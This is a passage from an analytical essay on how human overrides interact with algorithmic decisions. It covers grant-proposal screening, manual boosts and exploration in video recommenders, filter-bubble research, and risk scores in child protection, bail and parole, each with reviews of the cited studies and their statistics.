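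Those evaluators worried that knowing about a flag would sway them, and many questioned whether the savings justified the trouble. The selection process costs about 3% of the programme's budget, or roughly €750,000 a year. Removing 63 of 493 proposals before review would save less than €100,000 of that, even if the cost fell in proportion. The loss from wrongly removing a winner may also be small, since the next-best proposal gets the money and the loss is only the difference between the two. The foundation's main aim was to spare its reviewers' time.

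Some evaluators suggested a lottery instead. The foundation declined, partly because about 30% of the proposals that reach reviewers are still immature and partly because its interviews often reverse the written scores.

A more serious problem is that the foundation can no longer see how the proposals it removes would have done. In 2022 every flagged proposal got a full review, but those removed since then have no scores, and the foundation plans to add them to the training data as examples of the bottom class. Under the live system, the eventual winner that the models flagged and the evaluators discarded in 2022 might have become a training example that led the models to flag similar proposals. Li and colleagues avoided this problem in their hiring study by not counting applicants without an interview as failures. Applicants to the foundation also had no way to appeal, which Carbonell Cortés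 and colleagues consider the main shortcoming.

The foundation could break the loop with little extra work by sending ten randomly chosen proposals from those the models removed to full review each year. The ten would rarely include a winner, but their review scores would show within months whether the models were still removing the right proposals.

The funder has kept using the system. In the 2025 round the models flagged 122 of 714 applications (17%), down from 21% in the 2022 trial, according to Briefly's *When AI rejects your grant proposal*. These rates can't show whether the models flag novel work more often. The 2022 data could be used to test this, because every proposal was both screened by the models and scored independently. Researchers could measure novelty by new keyword pairs, as in the medical-school experiment, and check whether the models flagged novel proposals more often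 than conventional ones with the same review score.

The answer might not apply to the general-purpose language models that reviewers could now use. The foundation's models only sort text into classes learned from past scores. A general-purpose model can explain its objections, and a funder can instruct it to look for unusual strengths, so it may make different mistakes. It may still favor proposals written like successful ones, as résumé screeners do.

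### How good the exceptions are

Many unusual proposals are unusual because they are bad, and most of this evidence can be read as supporting that view. Lone support did not predict citations, and most of the proposals rescued in Spain did not succeed. A funder that wants to take more risks could also simply lower its cut-off. Wang reports that when a temporary budget increase let one American institute fund 165 grants below its normal cut-off, they received about as many citations per dollar as 458 grants above it, with no statistically clear difference.

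These results mostly concern average quality, but the case for exceptions depends on the occasional proposal that turns out to be very important. Testing whether exceptions produce more of these would take a long time. Suppose 10% of ordinary grants and 15% of golden-ticket grants lead to a major result. A funder would need about 680 grants of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. At 21 tickets a year, awarding that many would take more than 30 years.

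Villum Fonden could get a partial answer sooner by sending each proposal that had a decisive vote to three new reviewers. If the lone 9 was a mistake, the new scores for a proposal like D should average about 3. If some competent people can see what the enthusiast saw, the scores should be higher, and perhaps as divided as before. High scores would vindicate the ticket, but low scores would be harder to interpret because the new reviewers may misread novel work in the same way as the old ones.

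## Video feeds: what a recommender learns from a manual boost

A video platform can find out within seconds whether someone will watch an unusual video and show it to thousands of other people the same evening, whereas a research funder may wait years to learn whether an unusual project deserved its grant. Mistakes in a feed should therefore be easy to find and correct, but they can still last a long time because the platform gets no responses from people who are never shown the video.

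### How a feed chooses videos

Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, describe the recommender, the software that chooses what to show, at one of China's largest short-video platforms, which has over 400 million daily users. When someone opens the app, the recommender narrows billions of videos to several million candidates and scores each one for that user. The score depends on the video's features, on circumstances such as the time of day, and on the user's embedding, a long list of numbers that summarises the tastes shown by past viewing. The score combines predictions of how long the user will watch and whether they will like or share the video, weighted according to the platform's business goals. The recommender sends the 10 to 20 highest-scoring videos to the user's phone. The platform records how the user responds and retrains the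 recommender on these records in batches.

The cut-off is therefore whatever the last of those videos scored, and a boost that gets one video into the feed pushes another out.

An average user receives about 400 videos a day and watches about 120 of them for at least five seconds. Each video fills the screen and plays automatically, so every video shown produces a response, but a topic that rarely appears produces few responses. Suppose a user would watch 45% of pottery videos, compared with 30% of videos in general, and pottery makes up 0.5% of the feed. The user sees 14 pottery videos in a week, so the estimated watching rate has a standard error of about 13 percentage points, nearly as large as the 15-point difference the platform needs to detect. If pottery made up 5% of the feed, the standard error would be about four points.

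If the user happens to skip most of the first few pottery videos, the platform may cut pottery to one video a week. It would then need 14 weeks to collect as many responses as it used to get in one. The platform also learns from other people's responses, which partly make up for the missing data, but they help least with a taste that doesn't fit the user's other tastes.

### Whether recommendations narrow people's choices

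Critics worry that this feedback loop creates filter bubbles, in which people see little except more of what they have already chosen. The effect could be large, since *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (2026) reports nearly 97 billion hours of Netflix viewing, and recommendations account for 80% of those hours.

In *The Diversity Paradox Revisited*, Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026) simulated two years of shopping and music listening. They started from the real records of 1,021 Amazon customers and 366 users of the music site Last.fm, and had simulated versions of these people make new choices each day. The adoption rate was the probability that a simulated person picked something from a list of 20 recommendations. Otherwise, the person chose from a mixture of generally popular items (40%), their own past favourites (40%) and random unfamiliar items (20%).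 Each month the researchers retrained the recommender on the choices it had helped to produce. They tested eight recommenders at five adoption rates between 0 and 100%.

To measure diversity, they used the Gini coefficient:

G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |wᵢ − wⱼ| / (2d²w̄).

Here wᵢ is the number of times a person has chosen item i, d is the number of different items in the person's history, and w̄ is the average number of times they chose each one. A higher Gini means less diversity. Someone who has bought four products five times each has a Gini of 0, while someone who has bought one product 17 times and three others once each has a Gini of 0.6. The collective Gini applies the same formula to the total sales or plays of each item.

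At the end of the two years, people who relied more on recommendations generally had more diverse histories, with a slight difference in the shopping data and a much larger one in the music data. But within every simulation, individual diversity fell from month to month. Suppose the average Gini rises from 0.50 to 0.60 without recommendations and from 0.40 to 0.50 with them. If we compare only the final values, recommendations seem to broaden people's choices, even though the people who used them choose more narrowly than when they started.

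Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2025) had concluded a few months earlier, in *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops*, that the loop increases individual diversity. I think the 2026 study goes too far in calling that increase illusory. Diversity fell at every adoption rate, including zero, so the fall alone can't show that recommendations narrow anyone's choices. Isolating the effect of recommendations requires comparing adoption rates.

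The measure may also explain part of the fall, because it covers a person's whole history. Suppose half of a shopper's purchases are coffee and the other half are things they have never bought before. Their Gini coefficient rises from 0.17 after four purchases to 0.41 after 20, although their behaviour has not changed.

The collective results depended on the recommender. On the Amazon data, SpectralCF raised the collective Gini from 0.71 with no adoption to 0.95 with full adoption. Its recommendations covered less than 2% of the items even before the simulation began. In one example, raising adoption from 20% to 80% increased coffee purchases by 36% and cut electrical outlet purchases by 86%. ItemKNN, which recommends items that often go with a person's earlier purchases, covered 61% of the items and sent some of the extra demand to niche products. On the music data, concentration changed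 much less, and the top-ranked music gained repeat plays rather than new listeners.

Field evidence is just as divided. Barlacchi and colleagues cite studies of Spotify in which recommendations made people's listening less diverse, and work by Lee and Hosanagar, who found that recommendations led individual shoppers to explore more while concentrating total sales on fewer products. One large experiment found no short-term filter-bubble effect on political attitudes, whereas another study found that chains of recommendations on YouTube led to more extreme content. Both findings can be true, since people can see more extreme videos without changing their minds, at least for a while.

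Whether a recommender narrows viewing also depends on what it is compared with. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025) uses a statistical model of Netflix viewing to estimate the effects of replacing the current system. Ranking titles by popularity would cut engagement by 12% and make viewing much less diverse. Matrix factorisation, an older personalisation method, would cut engagement by 4% and also greatly reduce diversity. Random recommendations would cut engagement by 16% and barely improve diversity. So Netflix's current system probably broadens viewing compared with a simpler recommender, but the estimates don't show whether a subscriber's choices narrow over several years.

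Researchers seldom test remedies for long enough to answer such questions. In *Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, Stoecker, Bayer and Weber (2025) screened 347 papers for remedies tested on live users or over repeated rounds of retraining, and found 24. They also cite a survey in which 115 of 127 studies used fixed data and never updated the model, and simulations in which remedies that worked at first failed after more retraining.

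In a letter published by Senator Blackburn's office (2026), two American senators, citing Bloomberg, write that TikTok tested its "filter bubble prevention" by withholding it from a control group of about 10% of its American users. The feature aimed to stop the feed from repeatedly showing videos on subjects such as sadness and extreme dieting. The control group reportedly included about 15 million people, some of them children. One was a 16-year-old who died by suicide within weeks of TikTok placing him in the group, although this doesn't establish that the feature would have saved him. The senators asked for the test's results.

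A control group was probably the best way to learn whether the feature worked. But TikTok's test put the people without the feature at risk, whereas a retailer that ignores a buyer's override in some stores risks a little profit. TikTok could have left children out of the control group, ended the test as soon as it had an answer, and judged the feature by exposure to harmful videos before considering its effect on viewing time.

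### A campaign to send people to bed

Luo and colleagues studied a manual boost that was also meant to protect users. The Chinese platform asked 28 celebrities, including actors, singers and a pianist, to record short videos telling viewers that it was late and time to sleep. It then randomly assigned 10% of its users to a treatment group for a campaign from 29 April to 6 May 2022. Between 1 and 5 a.m., the score of a reminder video for a user in that group was

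score = f(user, video, context) + b,

where f is the ordinary score and b is a fixed bonus whose size the platform did not disclose. Unlike the exploration bonus in the hiring study, b did not depend on how much the platform already knew. It didn't guarantee that a reminder would appear, and it ended for each user once one had. The boost therefore changed at most about one in 400 of a typical user's videos on a single day.

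The researchers compared 100,000 users from the treatment group with 100,000 from the control group. During the campaign, late-night use was 14.75% higher in the treatment group. Total use was 2.18% higher, which is a little over two minutes a day for someone who averages 1.8 hours.

About 18% of the treatment group received a reminder, compared with 2% of the control group. If the boost affected only the people who received a reminder because of it, the implied effect on them is much larger: a 13.5% increase in total use and a 93% increase in late-night use. But the 93% is misleading because it is relative to an average user's late-night use. Only people already on the app after 1 a.m. could get the boost, and they presumably used it at night more than average, so the increase was a smaller share of their own late-night use.

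Late-night use was still 6.9% higher in the first week after the boost ended and 3.6% higher in the eighth. Total use stayed 0.8–1% higher for six weeks, after which the researchers could not distinguish the effect from zero.

The reminders may have worked on a few people. Among users who hadn't opened the app at night in the week before the campaign, late-night use was about 2% lower in the treatment group, but that estimate is only marginally significant.

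### The inaction zone

Luo and colleagues think the platform had been underestimating some users' taste for celebrity videos. In their model, m₀ is the platform's current estimate of how much of the feed a group of users would like a topic to fill, and θ is the true figure. With new evidence, the estimate moves on average to

(1 − ω)m₀ + ωθ, where ω = τ₁/(τₘ + τ₁).

τₘ is the precision of the old estimate, and τ₁ is the precision of the new evidence. Changing the feed has costs, such as retraining, so the platform acts only if the new estimate differs from the old one by more than a threshold. Smaller differences fall in what the researchers call the inaction zone.

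Suppose the platform gives celebrity videos 2% of the feed, users would prefer 10%, and the threshold for changing the feed is two percentage points. Ordinary viewing includes few celebrity videos, so it provides weak evidence, with ω at 0.1. The platform's estimate of what users prefer rises from 2% to 2.8%, which is too small a change to alter the feed. A boost that shows people more celebrity videos might raise ω to 0.5. The estimate then rises to 6%, and the platform changes the feed. Luo and colleagues call this forced exploration, because the boost produces evidence that the platform would not otherwise have collected. The effect continues after the boost ends because the platform keeps the new estimate.

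The model covers only one round of evidence. If the platform kept its old records, many weeks of weak evidence could push the estimate past the threshold without a boost. For the error to last, the platform would have to discard old data or show so few celebrity videos that it learned almost nothing. Luo and colleagues present the threshold as a simplification, not as something they could observe.

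### Did the recommender change, or did the users?

The researchers could not observe the retraining either, so they looked for signs of it in what people did and what the platform showed them. The boost worked as intended. About a third of the sample never used the app at night during the campaign, and total use among these people was the same in both groups. Viewing of live streams, which the boosted ranking does not control, did not change either. These results make it less likely that the celebrities simply made people like the app more.

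The feed also changed across 38 categories of video, both during and after the campaign. Categories that were common in the feeds of celebrity fans tended to gain share, as they should if the platform had revised its estimates of people's tastes. But celebrity entertainment itself gained only 1.5% in share during the campaign and 0.6% over the next eight weeks, while games gained 3.9% in both periods. After the campaign, users received about one extra games video a day and about one extra celebrity video every five or six days. If the platform had discovered an unmet taste for celebrities, I would expect celebrity videos to have gained more than games.

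Another possibility is that the reminders worked as advertisements for celebrities. To test this, Luo and colleagues separated what the platform showed from what people watched:

videos watched = videos recommended × share of recommended videos watched.

People watched a larger share of the videos they received in almost every category, and the increase had no clear relation to a category's link with celebrities (p = 0.23). The researchers conclude that the recommender had become better at choosing videos within each category. If the boost had worked as an advertisement, the increase should have been larger for celebrity videos and similar ones. The lack of a clear relation counts against that explanation, but not strongly, because 38 categories are too few to rule out a moderate relation.

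The model also predicts the largest changes among users who previously saw a moderate number of celebrity videos. This is because the platform should already have a good estimate of fans' tastes, and people who see hardly any celebrity videos may really dislike them. The estimates roughly match this prediction, with celebrity videos' share of the feed rising by 1.1% and 1.7% in the two moderate groups and hardly at all among the fans. However, the differences between the groups are not statistically significant. The standard errors also treat each user's days as independent, which makes small changes in the feed look more certain than they are.

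Habit seems to me a more serious rival explanation. Someone who stays up late during the campaign may keep doing so for weeks. Luo and colleagues reply that a habit would repeat people's earlier viewing and not change the mix of videos. But the ordinary score uses the time of day. If late-night feeds contain more games and anime and fewer videos about books, someone who starts staying up later will get a different mix even if the platform's estimate of their tastes stays the same. Comparing the two groups' feeds at the same hour would help test this.

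It is also surprising that the platform could have learned so much about a user from one short video. Millions of people probably saw the reminders. The platform trains on pooled data, so it would have learned a lot from their responses, but this would have changed the control group's feeds as well. Luo and colleagues note that this would make the measured effect too small. A lasting difference between the groups must therefore come mostly from what the platform learned about individual users, each of whom got at most one boosted reminder. Perhaps watching the reminder led to a few similar recommendations, and the user's responses to those led to more.

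The platform could look for the cause of the lasting effect by boosting the videos for two groups and including only one group's responses to them in the training data. If the effect lasted only in that group, retraining would be the likely cause. If it lasted in both, the users had probably changed.

Either way, the campaign did not achieve its aim. It was a strategic exception, made to promote sleep, to a score that measures viewing. If Luo and colleagues are right, the platform then used people's responses to improve its predictions of viewing. They suggest that platforms could use such campaigns to discover neglected tastes, but acknowledge that this conflicts with using them to improve well-being. They measured time on the app, so the experiment can't show whether users were glad they stayed up to watch the videos.

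### TikTok's heating button

TikTok staff could push chosen videos into users' feeds with a tool known internally as "heating". Forbes revealed the practice in 2023, citing internal documents and six current and former employees of TikTok or its parent company, ByteDance. According to Gizmodo's *Behind the Scenes, TikTok Employees Are Pulling the Strings of Virality*, which summarises the Forbes report, heating practically guaranteed a video a certain number of views. The sleep campaign's boost, by contrast, only improved a video's chances.

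An internal TikTok policy let staff heat videos to attract influencers, promote diverse content, push important information, or promote relevant videos that the recommender had missed. Promoting a missed video is an override that relies on information from outside the recommender, while promoting diverse content could be exploratory. Attracting an influencer is strategic, because TikTok wanted the business relationship whether or not viewers liked the video.

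Using one tool for all these purposes makes the results hard to judge. If heated videos do badly after the push ends, staff may be poor at spotting missed videos, or they may mostly have been heating videos for business partners. The company could tell the difference only by recording the reason for each push.

According to an internal document that Forbes obtained, heated (manually boosted) videos made up 1–2% of daily views. TikTok replied that only a few people in the US could approve videos for promotion there, and that such videos made up about 0.002% of videos in the main feed. Both figures can be right if TikTok counted each video once and Forbes counted views, but the average heated video would then need 500 to 1,000 times as many views as the average video. If TikTok meant 0.002% of the videos people see in their feeds, the figures conflict, unless heating was far rarer in the US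 than elsewhere.

Some TikTok employees broke company policy by heating their own accounts or those of spouses and other people they knew. One account gained more than three million views this way. TheWrap's *That Was Easy! TikTok Making Videos Go Viral* adds that contractors helped decide what to promote, and that the policy left room for personal taste. Golden tickets also rely on one person's enthusiasm, but they are strictly rationed, whereas a heating policy with a long list of acceptable reasons makes it easy for staff to justify a favour.

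Viewers and other creators could not tell which videos staff had heated, because TikTok did not label them as it labels advertisements. Other creators were competing with those videos for places in the feed, and a creator whose views fell might have wrongly blamed the quality of their own videos. Influencers considering a deal with TikTok saw inflated view counts, which, according to Forbes, was part of the purpose.

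Heating can also affect the feed after the push ends. If the recommender treats forced views as ordinary evidence of popularity, it may keep promoting the video or others like it without staff intending it to.

The joint venture responsible for TikTok's American user data has promised to retrain the recommendation algorithm on that data, according to a statement published by the investment firm Silver Lake. Senator Markey's office (2026) complains in a letter that the venture has not explained what this retraining means, including whether it covers the whole system. Retraining might not remove the effects of past heating, because the old viewing records presumably include people's responses to heated videos.

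### Exploration as part of the ranking

A platform can also try out little-known videos without asking staff to pick them. *Online Matching* (2023) describes a bandit system, which continually divides its recommendations between videos that have already done well and videos with little or no record. One of its experiments used a pool of roughly ten million recently uploaded videos. A bandit system suits a feed better than manual boosting, since staff could watch only a tiny fraction of those videos.

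Ordinary experiments tend not to measure the benefit of exploration. Suppose a platform gives 5% of its users an exploring feed, and they discover a very good pottery video. The recommender will soon show that video to everyone else who likes pottery, including the control group. Both groups benefit equally, but only the exploring group sat through the failed recommendations, so the experiment makes exploration look purely harmful.

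*Long-Term Value of Exploration* (2023) avoids this by dividing the videos as well as the users. If 5% of users have the exploring feed, they explore only a random 5% of the videos, and a control group has a separate set, so a discovery in one set can't help the other group. Matching the proportions also keeps the amount of exploration realistic. If full use of the system would give each new video ten exploratory showings, 5% of users would provide only half a showing per video when spread over all the videos, but the full ten when limited to 5% of them.

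The researchers measure success by the "discoverable corpus", the number of videos that receive more than a given number of positive responses within a given time after the exploration. They use seven days for short-term growth and three months for long-term growth. The longer period matters because a new video can get a burst of attention from the exploration itself. A video that still attracts positive responses three months later has probably found an audience. They also check that exploration does not reduce users' engagement too much, since a platform could enlarge the corpus by filling everyone's feed with unknown videos.

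Making more videos discoverable mainly benefits creators at first. Whether viewers gain in the long run depends on whether they watch the additional videos or would have been just as happy with the old ones. The sleep campaign offers some evidence that a small change can affect viewing for weeks, but the platform chose those videos because of who was in them, and the campaign aimed to reduce viewing rather than increase it.

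Manual boosts could borrow from these experiments. When staff pick out videos that the recommender has missed, the platform could boost nine-tenths of them and leave a randomly chosen tenth to the ordinary ranking. If the boosted videos were no more popular than the others three months later, the boosts would have had no lasting effect. When a platform boosts a video to please a business partner, it could label the video for viewers and leave the resulting views out of the training data, so that the boost wouldn't affect recommendations after the campaign.

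## Courts, parole and child protection: what mistaken overrides can teach

If a court releases the wrong defendant, or a child-protection office ignores the wrong call, somebody may get badly hurt. Public bodies that use scores for these decisions therefore usually let an official overrule a score, but this helps only if officials overrule the scores that are wrong.

### A fault at a child-protection hotline

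Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, runs a hotline for reports of child abuse and neglect. Staff either screen a call in, which starts an investigation, or screen it out. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that scored each call from 1 to 20. One model predicted whether the authorities would later remove the child from home, and another whether somebody would call about the child again. Staff saw the highest score for any child in the family. If a child's score for removal was 18 or more, the default was to investigate, and staff needed a supervisor's approval to screen the call out.

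Until February 2019, a fault in the tool's database queries meant they sometimes returned zeros in place of real figures, such as those on a family's earlier contact with child services. As a result, many scores were too low. Staff did not know about the fault, but they could look up the correct records, and they had heard the call.

In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) used the fault to test whether staff followed scores blindly, comparing the score on the screen with the one the tool should have produced from the correct records. Their later, fuller analysis covers 12,680 calls from before the tool was introduced and 10,946 from after.

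The tool influenced staff. Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova found that investigations rose from 65% to 77% of the calls that deserved a mandatory flag and fell from 61% to 49% of the rest. But staff did not simply obey the screen. They investigated more of the calls with wrongly low scores than of calls with the same true score and no error, whereas obeying the screen would have meant investigating fewer. The odds of an investigation were about 70% higher, enough to turn a 50% chance into 63%. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* also reports that when the score for removal was more than 12 points too low, staff were still as likely to investigate as when the screen showed a mandatory flag.

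Staff investigated calls with wrongly low scores more often than correctly scored ones, which is odd because correcting the error would only have made the rates equal. The likely reason is that the errors were not random. A zero can replace a real count only if the family has something on record, so families with wrongly low scores may have been at higher risk than even the corrected score suggested. Fogliato and colleagues therefore checked what the investigations led to. Among investigated calls, those with wrongly low scores had about 2.8 times the odds of ending in services for the family or a reopened case. Part of that gap may be automatic, because only a family with a history can have an old case reopened.

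The study is good evidence that people can catch a faulty score when they have the facts it is missing. Those facts were in the county's own files, and most errors were small. The study doesn't show that staff could improve on the tool when it worked properly, which is a much harder task.

### Supervisors, experience and race

The 2020 study concluded that staff departed from wrong scores even when they needed a supervisor's permission. The later analysis gives some reason to doubt this. Staff seemed more likely to investigate the 41 calls that got a mandatory flag by mistake than similar calls without a flag (p = 0.02, above the researchers' stricter threshold of 0.01). Investigations of the wrongly flagged calls were also less likely to lead to services or a reopened case. The approval rule may have led staff to investigate calls they would otherwise have dismissed, but 41 calls are too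 few to be sure.

Fogliato and colleagues wondered whether staff could spot the errors only because many of them had learned the job without the tool. If so, the skill would disappear as they retired. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cheng and Chouldechova, 2022) compared 11 senior screeners, who had worked before and after the tool arrived, with 16 juniors who had started afterwards and 49 temporary workers. Juniors followed the score slightly more closely. Each extra point raised their chance of investigating by about 1.1 percentage points, compared with 0.8 for seniors. At a score of 13, about the average, juniors were roughly six percentage points less likely than seniors to investigate a similar call.

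But all three groups compensated for the fault about equally. On calls without a mandatory flag, wrongly low scores raised investigation rates by 14 percentage points among both senior and temporary workers and by 15 among juniors. New staff could therefore still notice errors, although they worked alongside people trained in the old way, who may have taught them. Cheng and Chouldechova had no reliable measure of maltreatment and make no claim about which group decided better.

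Staff investigated 62% of calls about Black children and 53% of other calls. Fogliato and colleagues estimate that if the county had investigated the same number of calls but chosen those with the highest scores, the rates would have been 66% and 51%. Human decisions therefore reduced the gap from 15 points to nine, about what it had been before the tool. The gap in investigation rates between poor and better-off neighbourhoods shrank from 11 points to one. A smaller gap is fairer only if children in the groups compared face similar risks, and neither study could measure those risks directly.

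Cheng and Chouldechova found that the fault produced too-low scores more often for Black families, and that staff corrected for this. At any given displayed score, staff were still more likely to investigate calls about Black children, but the gap fell from 3.5 points to 0.2 once the researchers accounted for the fault. Auditors who relied on the displayed scores would have mistaken the staff's corrections for prejudice.

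### Bail judges compared with an algorithm

Judges who override a working algorithm do much worse. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2022) studies bail decisions in a large mid-Atlantic city in the United States. Judges there see a risk score and a recommendation to release or detain each defendant before trial, and they frequently override the recommendation in both directions. The study defines misconduct as missing a court date or being arrested for a new crime.

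A judge may override the algorithm because they view the defendant differently or because they prefer to release more or fewer people. To separate the two, Angelova and colleagues compare each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate. If a judge releases 70 of every 100 defendants, they compare misconduct among those 70 with misconduct among the 70 with the lowest risk scores. A judge who differed from the algorithm only in leniency would release the same 70 people, so any difference in misconduct must come from disagreement about who is risky.

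The judge will have jailed some of the 70 defendants whom the algorithm would release, so nobody can observe how they would have behaved if released. This is the selective labels problem. But the court assigns cases to judges more or less at random, and some judges jail very few people with low scores. For example, among defendants below a certain score, a judge who releases 80% might see a misconduct rate of 12%, and another who releases 90% might see 13%. Extending that trend suggests that the algorithm, which would release everybody below that score, would see a rate of about 14%. The method assumes that the trend continues beyond the most lenient judges.

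At the same release rates, judges' decisions led to 2.4 percentage points (about 15%) more misconduct than the algorithm's would have. Ninety percent of judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70% did no better than if they had overridden it at random. The 10% who beat the algorithm also tended to reduce the gap in release rates between white and non-white defendants who posed the same risk.

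The better judges seem to have stood out because they used information that the algorithm lacked. Angelova and colleagues built a second algorithm that predicted the judges' release decisions from the recorded facts. The better judges outperformed this imitation of themselves, so something outside the record must have helped them. The weaker judges did worse than their imitation, which suggests that whatever they noticed in court was mostly noise. The better judges overrode about as often as the others, and for similar scores and similar kinds of defendant. The two groups also differed little in age, politics or experience, although far fewer of the better judges had worked in law enforcement.

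The weaker judges also overreacted to recent events. After hearing a case in which an unrelated defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, they became much more likely to jail people with low scores. The better judges largely ignored such cases.

A court that wanted to let only its best judges override the algorithm would struggle to identify them. If around 16% of released defendants commit misconduct, the court would need about 1,800 released defendants per judge to have an 80% chance of detecting a 2.4-point difference between the rate under that judge and the rate under the algorithm, even if it knew the algorithm's rate exactly. A judge's past work in law enforcement is easier to establish, but it would be a crude and probably unfair basis for taking away the power to override.

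Judging overrides by misconduct is reasonable here because the law tells bail judges to consider only the risk of misconduct. Sentencing judges can also consider blame. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) describes a study by Stevenson and Doleac in which Virginia judges were lenient to young defendants despite their high risk scores. A judge can accept that a 19-year-old is likely to reoffend and still think the person is less to blame because of their age. Counting re-arrests would make that override look like a bad prediction, even though the judge agreed that the risk was high.

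### Strict and lenient overrides in Georgia

The results so far combine stricter and more lenient overrides. *Striking a Balance* (Assamidanov and Powell, 2023) examines them separately for people on parole in Georgia, who have been released from prison under supervision. A score from 1 to 10 determines the recommended level of supervision (standard, high or specialised), and parole officers can choose a stricter or more lenient one. Powell worked for the state's supervision department.

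The study covered 8,352 people whose scores were next to a boundary between levels. Officers overrode about a quarter of the recommendations. People whose officers chose stricter supervision were 5.2 to 8.0 percentage points less likely to be re-arrested within three years, depending on which other factors the researchers controlled for. Lenient overrides had no significant association with re-arrest. Taken at face value, this means officers can safely relax supervision for some people and spend the time on others.

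The department assigned officers to parolees at random, but officers did not choose their overrides at random, which weakens the evidence. Assamidanov and Powell argue that officers are stricter with people they consider dangerous, so the true benefit could be even larger. However, the parolees who got stricter supervision were older than average and had fewer earlier arrests for felonies, drugs and property crime, though more for violence, so they might have been arrested less often anyway. A better test would compare parolees randomly assigned to strict officers with those assigned to lenient ones, much as Angelova and colleagues compared judges.

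Even if closer supervision really helped the parolees officers chose, that would not show that officers chose the right people, because it might have helped randomly chosen parolees just as much. Showing that officers chose well would require evidence that closer supervision worked better for the people they chose than for others with the same score.

### Admissions officers and arbitrary scores

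These officials saw one score per case, although an equally good model might have produced a different one. Lee and colleagues tested whether such differences matter at a highly selective American university in 2021–22. They built two models that used the same information and were about equally accurate, but were trained on slightly different past data. The models gave more than 70% of applicants different scores on a scale of 1 to 10. For each of 19,545 applications, admissions officers saw the score from one of the two models, chosen at random.

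On average, applicants were not meaningfully more likely to be admitted when officers saw the more favourable score, even where the models disagreed a lot. This is reassuring for applicants, since the arbitrary choice of model did not decide their future. It is less clear how well the officers judged. They may have weighed the score sensibly against essays and references, or paid it little attention. Admissions have no agreed right answer to check their decisions against, and Lee and colleagues make no claim about who was right.

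The university also attached no default decision to the score and rejected or advanced nobody because of it, so an officer who disagreed had nothing to override. Kentucky's bail system shows how much a default can influence decisions. Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* compares cases in which judges did and did not receive a recommendation along with the prediction. Recommending leniency increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in borderline cases. The results fit the idea that a recommendation changes how much blame a judge would bear for a bad outcome. A judge who follows a recommendation to release someone can share the blame if the release goes wrong, whereas one who overrides a recommendation to detain bears it alone.

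### The value of a mistaken release

Copus, Spackman and Laqueur (2025), in *Error in the Loop*, accept that most overrides are mistakes but argue for keeping some of them because an algorithm can learn from the results. When a parole board releases someone the algorithm would have denied, the outcome goes into the data even if the release was a mistake. When the board instead denies someone the algorithm would have released, that outcome is lost because no one can observe how the person would have behaved on parole.

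New outcomes matter because the world changes after an algorithm is trained. Suppose an algorithm predicts a 45% re-arrest rate for prisoners with a certain kind of record, well above the board's limit of 30%, so it denies them all parole. The prison then introduces a treatment programme that cuts their true rate to 25%. The drop won't show up in the algorithm's data, because none of these prisoners go free. If board members override 50 of the denials, 12 or 13 of those released will be re-arrested on average. The new estimate of 25% has a standard error of about six points, so the old figure of 45% is no longer believable. This would be true even if the members had terrible reasons for all 50 releases.

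Copus and colleagues tested the argument on parole, credit and law-school admissions data by simulating people overriding some of an algorithm's denials. They found that the overrides significantly improved the predictive value of the newly generated data in all three settings, and that training an algorithm only on cases it has selected can significantly reduce its accuracy. Better prediction does not by itself show that the benefit outweighs the harm from bad releases or bad loans. Such simulations also depend on outcomes from people whom an earlier board, lender or school accepted, so they can't reveal much about the kinds of people whom everyone has always rejected.

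Copus and colleagues conclude from this that people should be allowed to override denials but not approvals. They think this rule is politically realistic because the public most wants human review of decisions that deny somebody a benefit. *How AI Can Learn From the Law* proposes a related system in which human experts review algorithmic decisions only on appeal. Few people appeal against being released or given a loan, so in practice most overrides would be of denials.

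Learning is a strong reason to allow overrides of denials but usually a weak reason to forbid overrides of approvals. If a board already releases 1,000 people a year on the algorithm's advice, blocking 50 of those releases makes its estimates only about 3% less precise. Releasing 50 people of a kind that is never released provides a fair amount of information where there was none. The ban on overriding approvals therefore has to rest mainly on evidence that people who override them tend to be wrong.

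There is some evidence of that for parole. In an earlier study, Laqueur and Copus estimated that a parole board could have more than doubled its release rate without increasing arrests, while also removing racial disparities in release. Given the power to block releases, a board like that would probably undo much of the algorithm's benefit. The bail study also supports this, although its headline figures cover overrides in both directions. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025), a paper on discrimination in algorithmic decisions, considers a lender who turns down an applicant after the model has tentatively predicted a low risk. It calls this the most troubling kind of override, since the human may be adding a bias that the model did not have.

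### Who bears the harm

A lender that approves a bad loan loses its own money but benefits from better predictions later. The borrower is also harmed, but chose to ask for the loan. A mistaken parole release may harm a stranger, who is robbed or assaulted and gains nothing from the improved algorithm. If the 45% prediction in the earlier example had been right, releasing the 50 prisoners would have led to 22 or 23 re-arrests.

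Never finding out also does harm, but the harm is harder to see. If 400 such prisoners come up for parole each year and the true re-arrest rate is 25%, the mistaken algorithm prevents 100 re-arrests but keeps 300 people in prison who would not have been arrested again. A board might reasonably keep all 400 in prison if the crimes prevented were murders, and release them if they were mostly minor drug offences. The board cannot work out from the data how many months of needless imprisonment are worth one prevented burglary.

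Under the proposal by Copus and colleagues, board members would release only prisoners they sincerely thought should go free, and the information gained would be a by-product. No single release would therefore be an experiment on the public. This defence is weaker for the institution, which would be keeping a practice it believes is mostly mistaken, partly because the mistakes are informative.

The board could reduce the danger by excluding people with a high predicted risk of serious violence, or by allowing overrides only for scores near the cut-off. Under either limit, the algorithm would have no data on how the excluded people would behave if released. The board could also release people with electronic monitoring, but it would then learn how they behave while monitored, which may differ from how they would behave otherwise.

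### Chosen exceptions and random ones

An algorithm can learn something reliable from an override only if the person released resembles the others who were denied release. People who are good at choosing exceptions will release those who differ from the rest.

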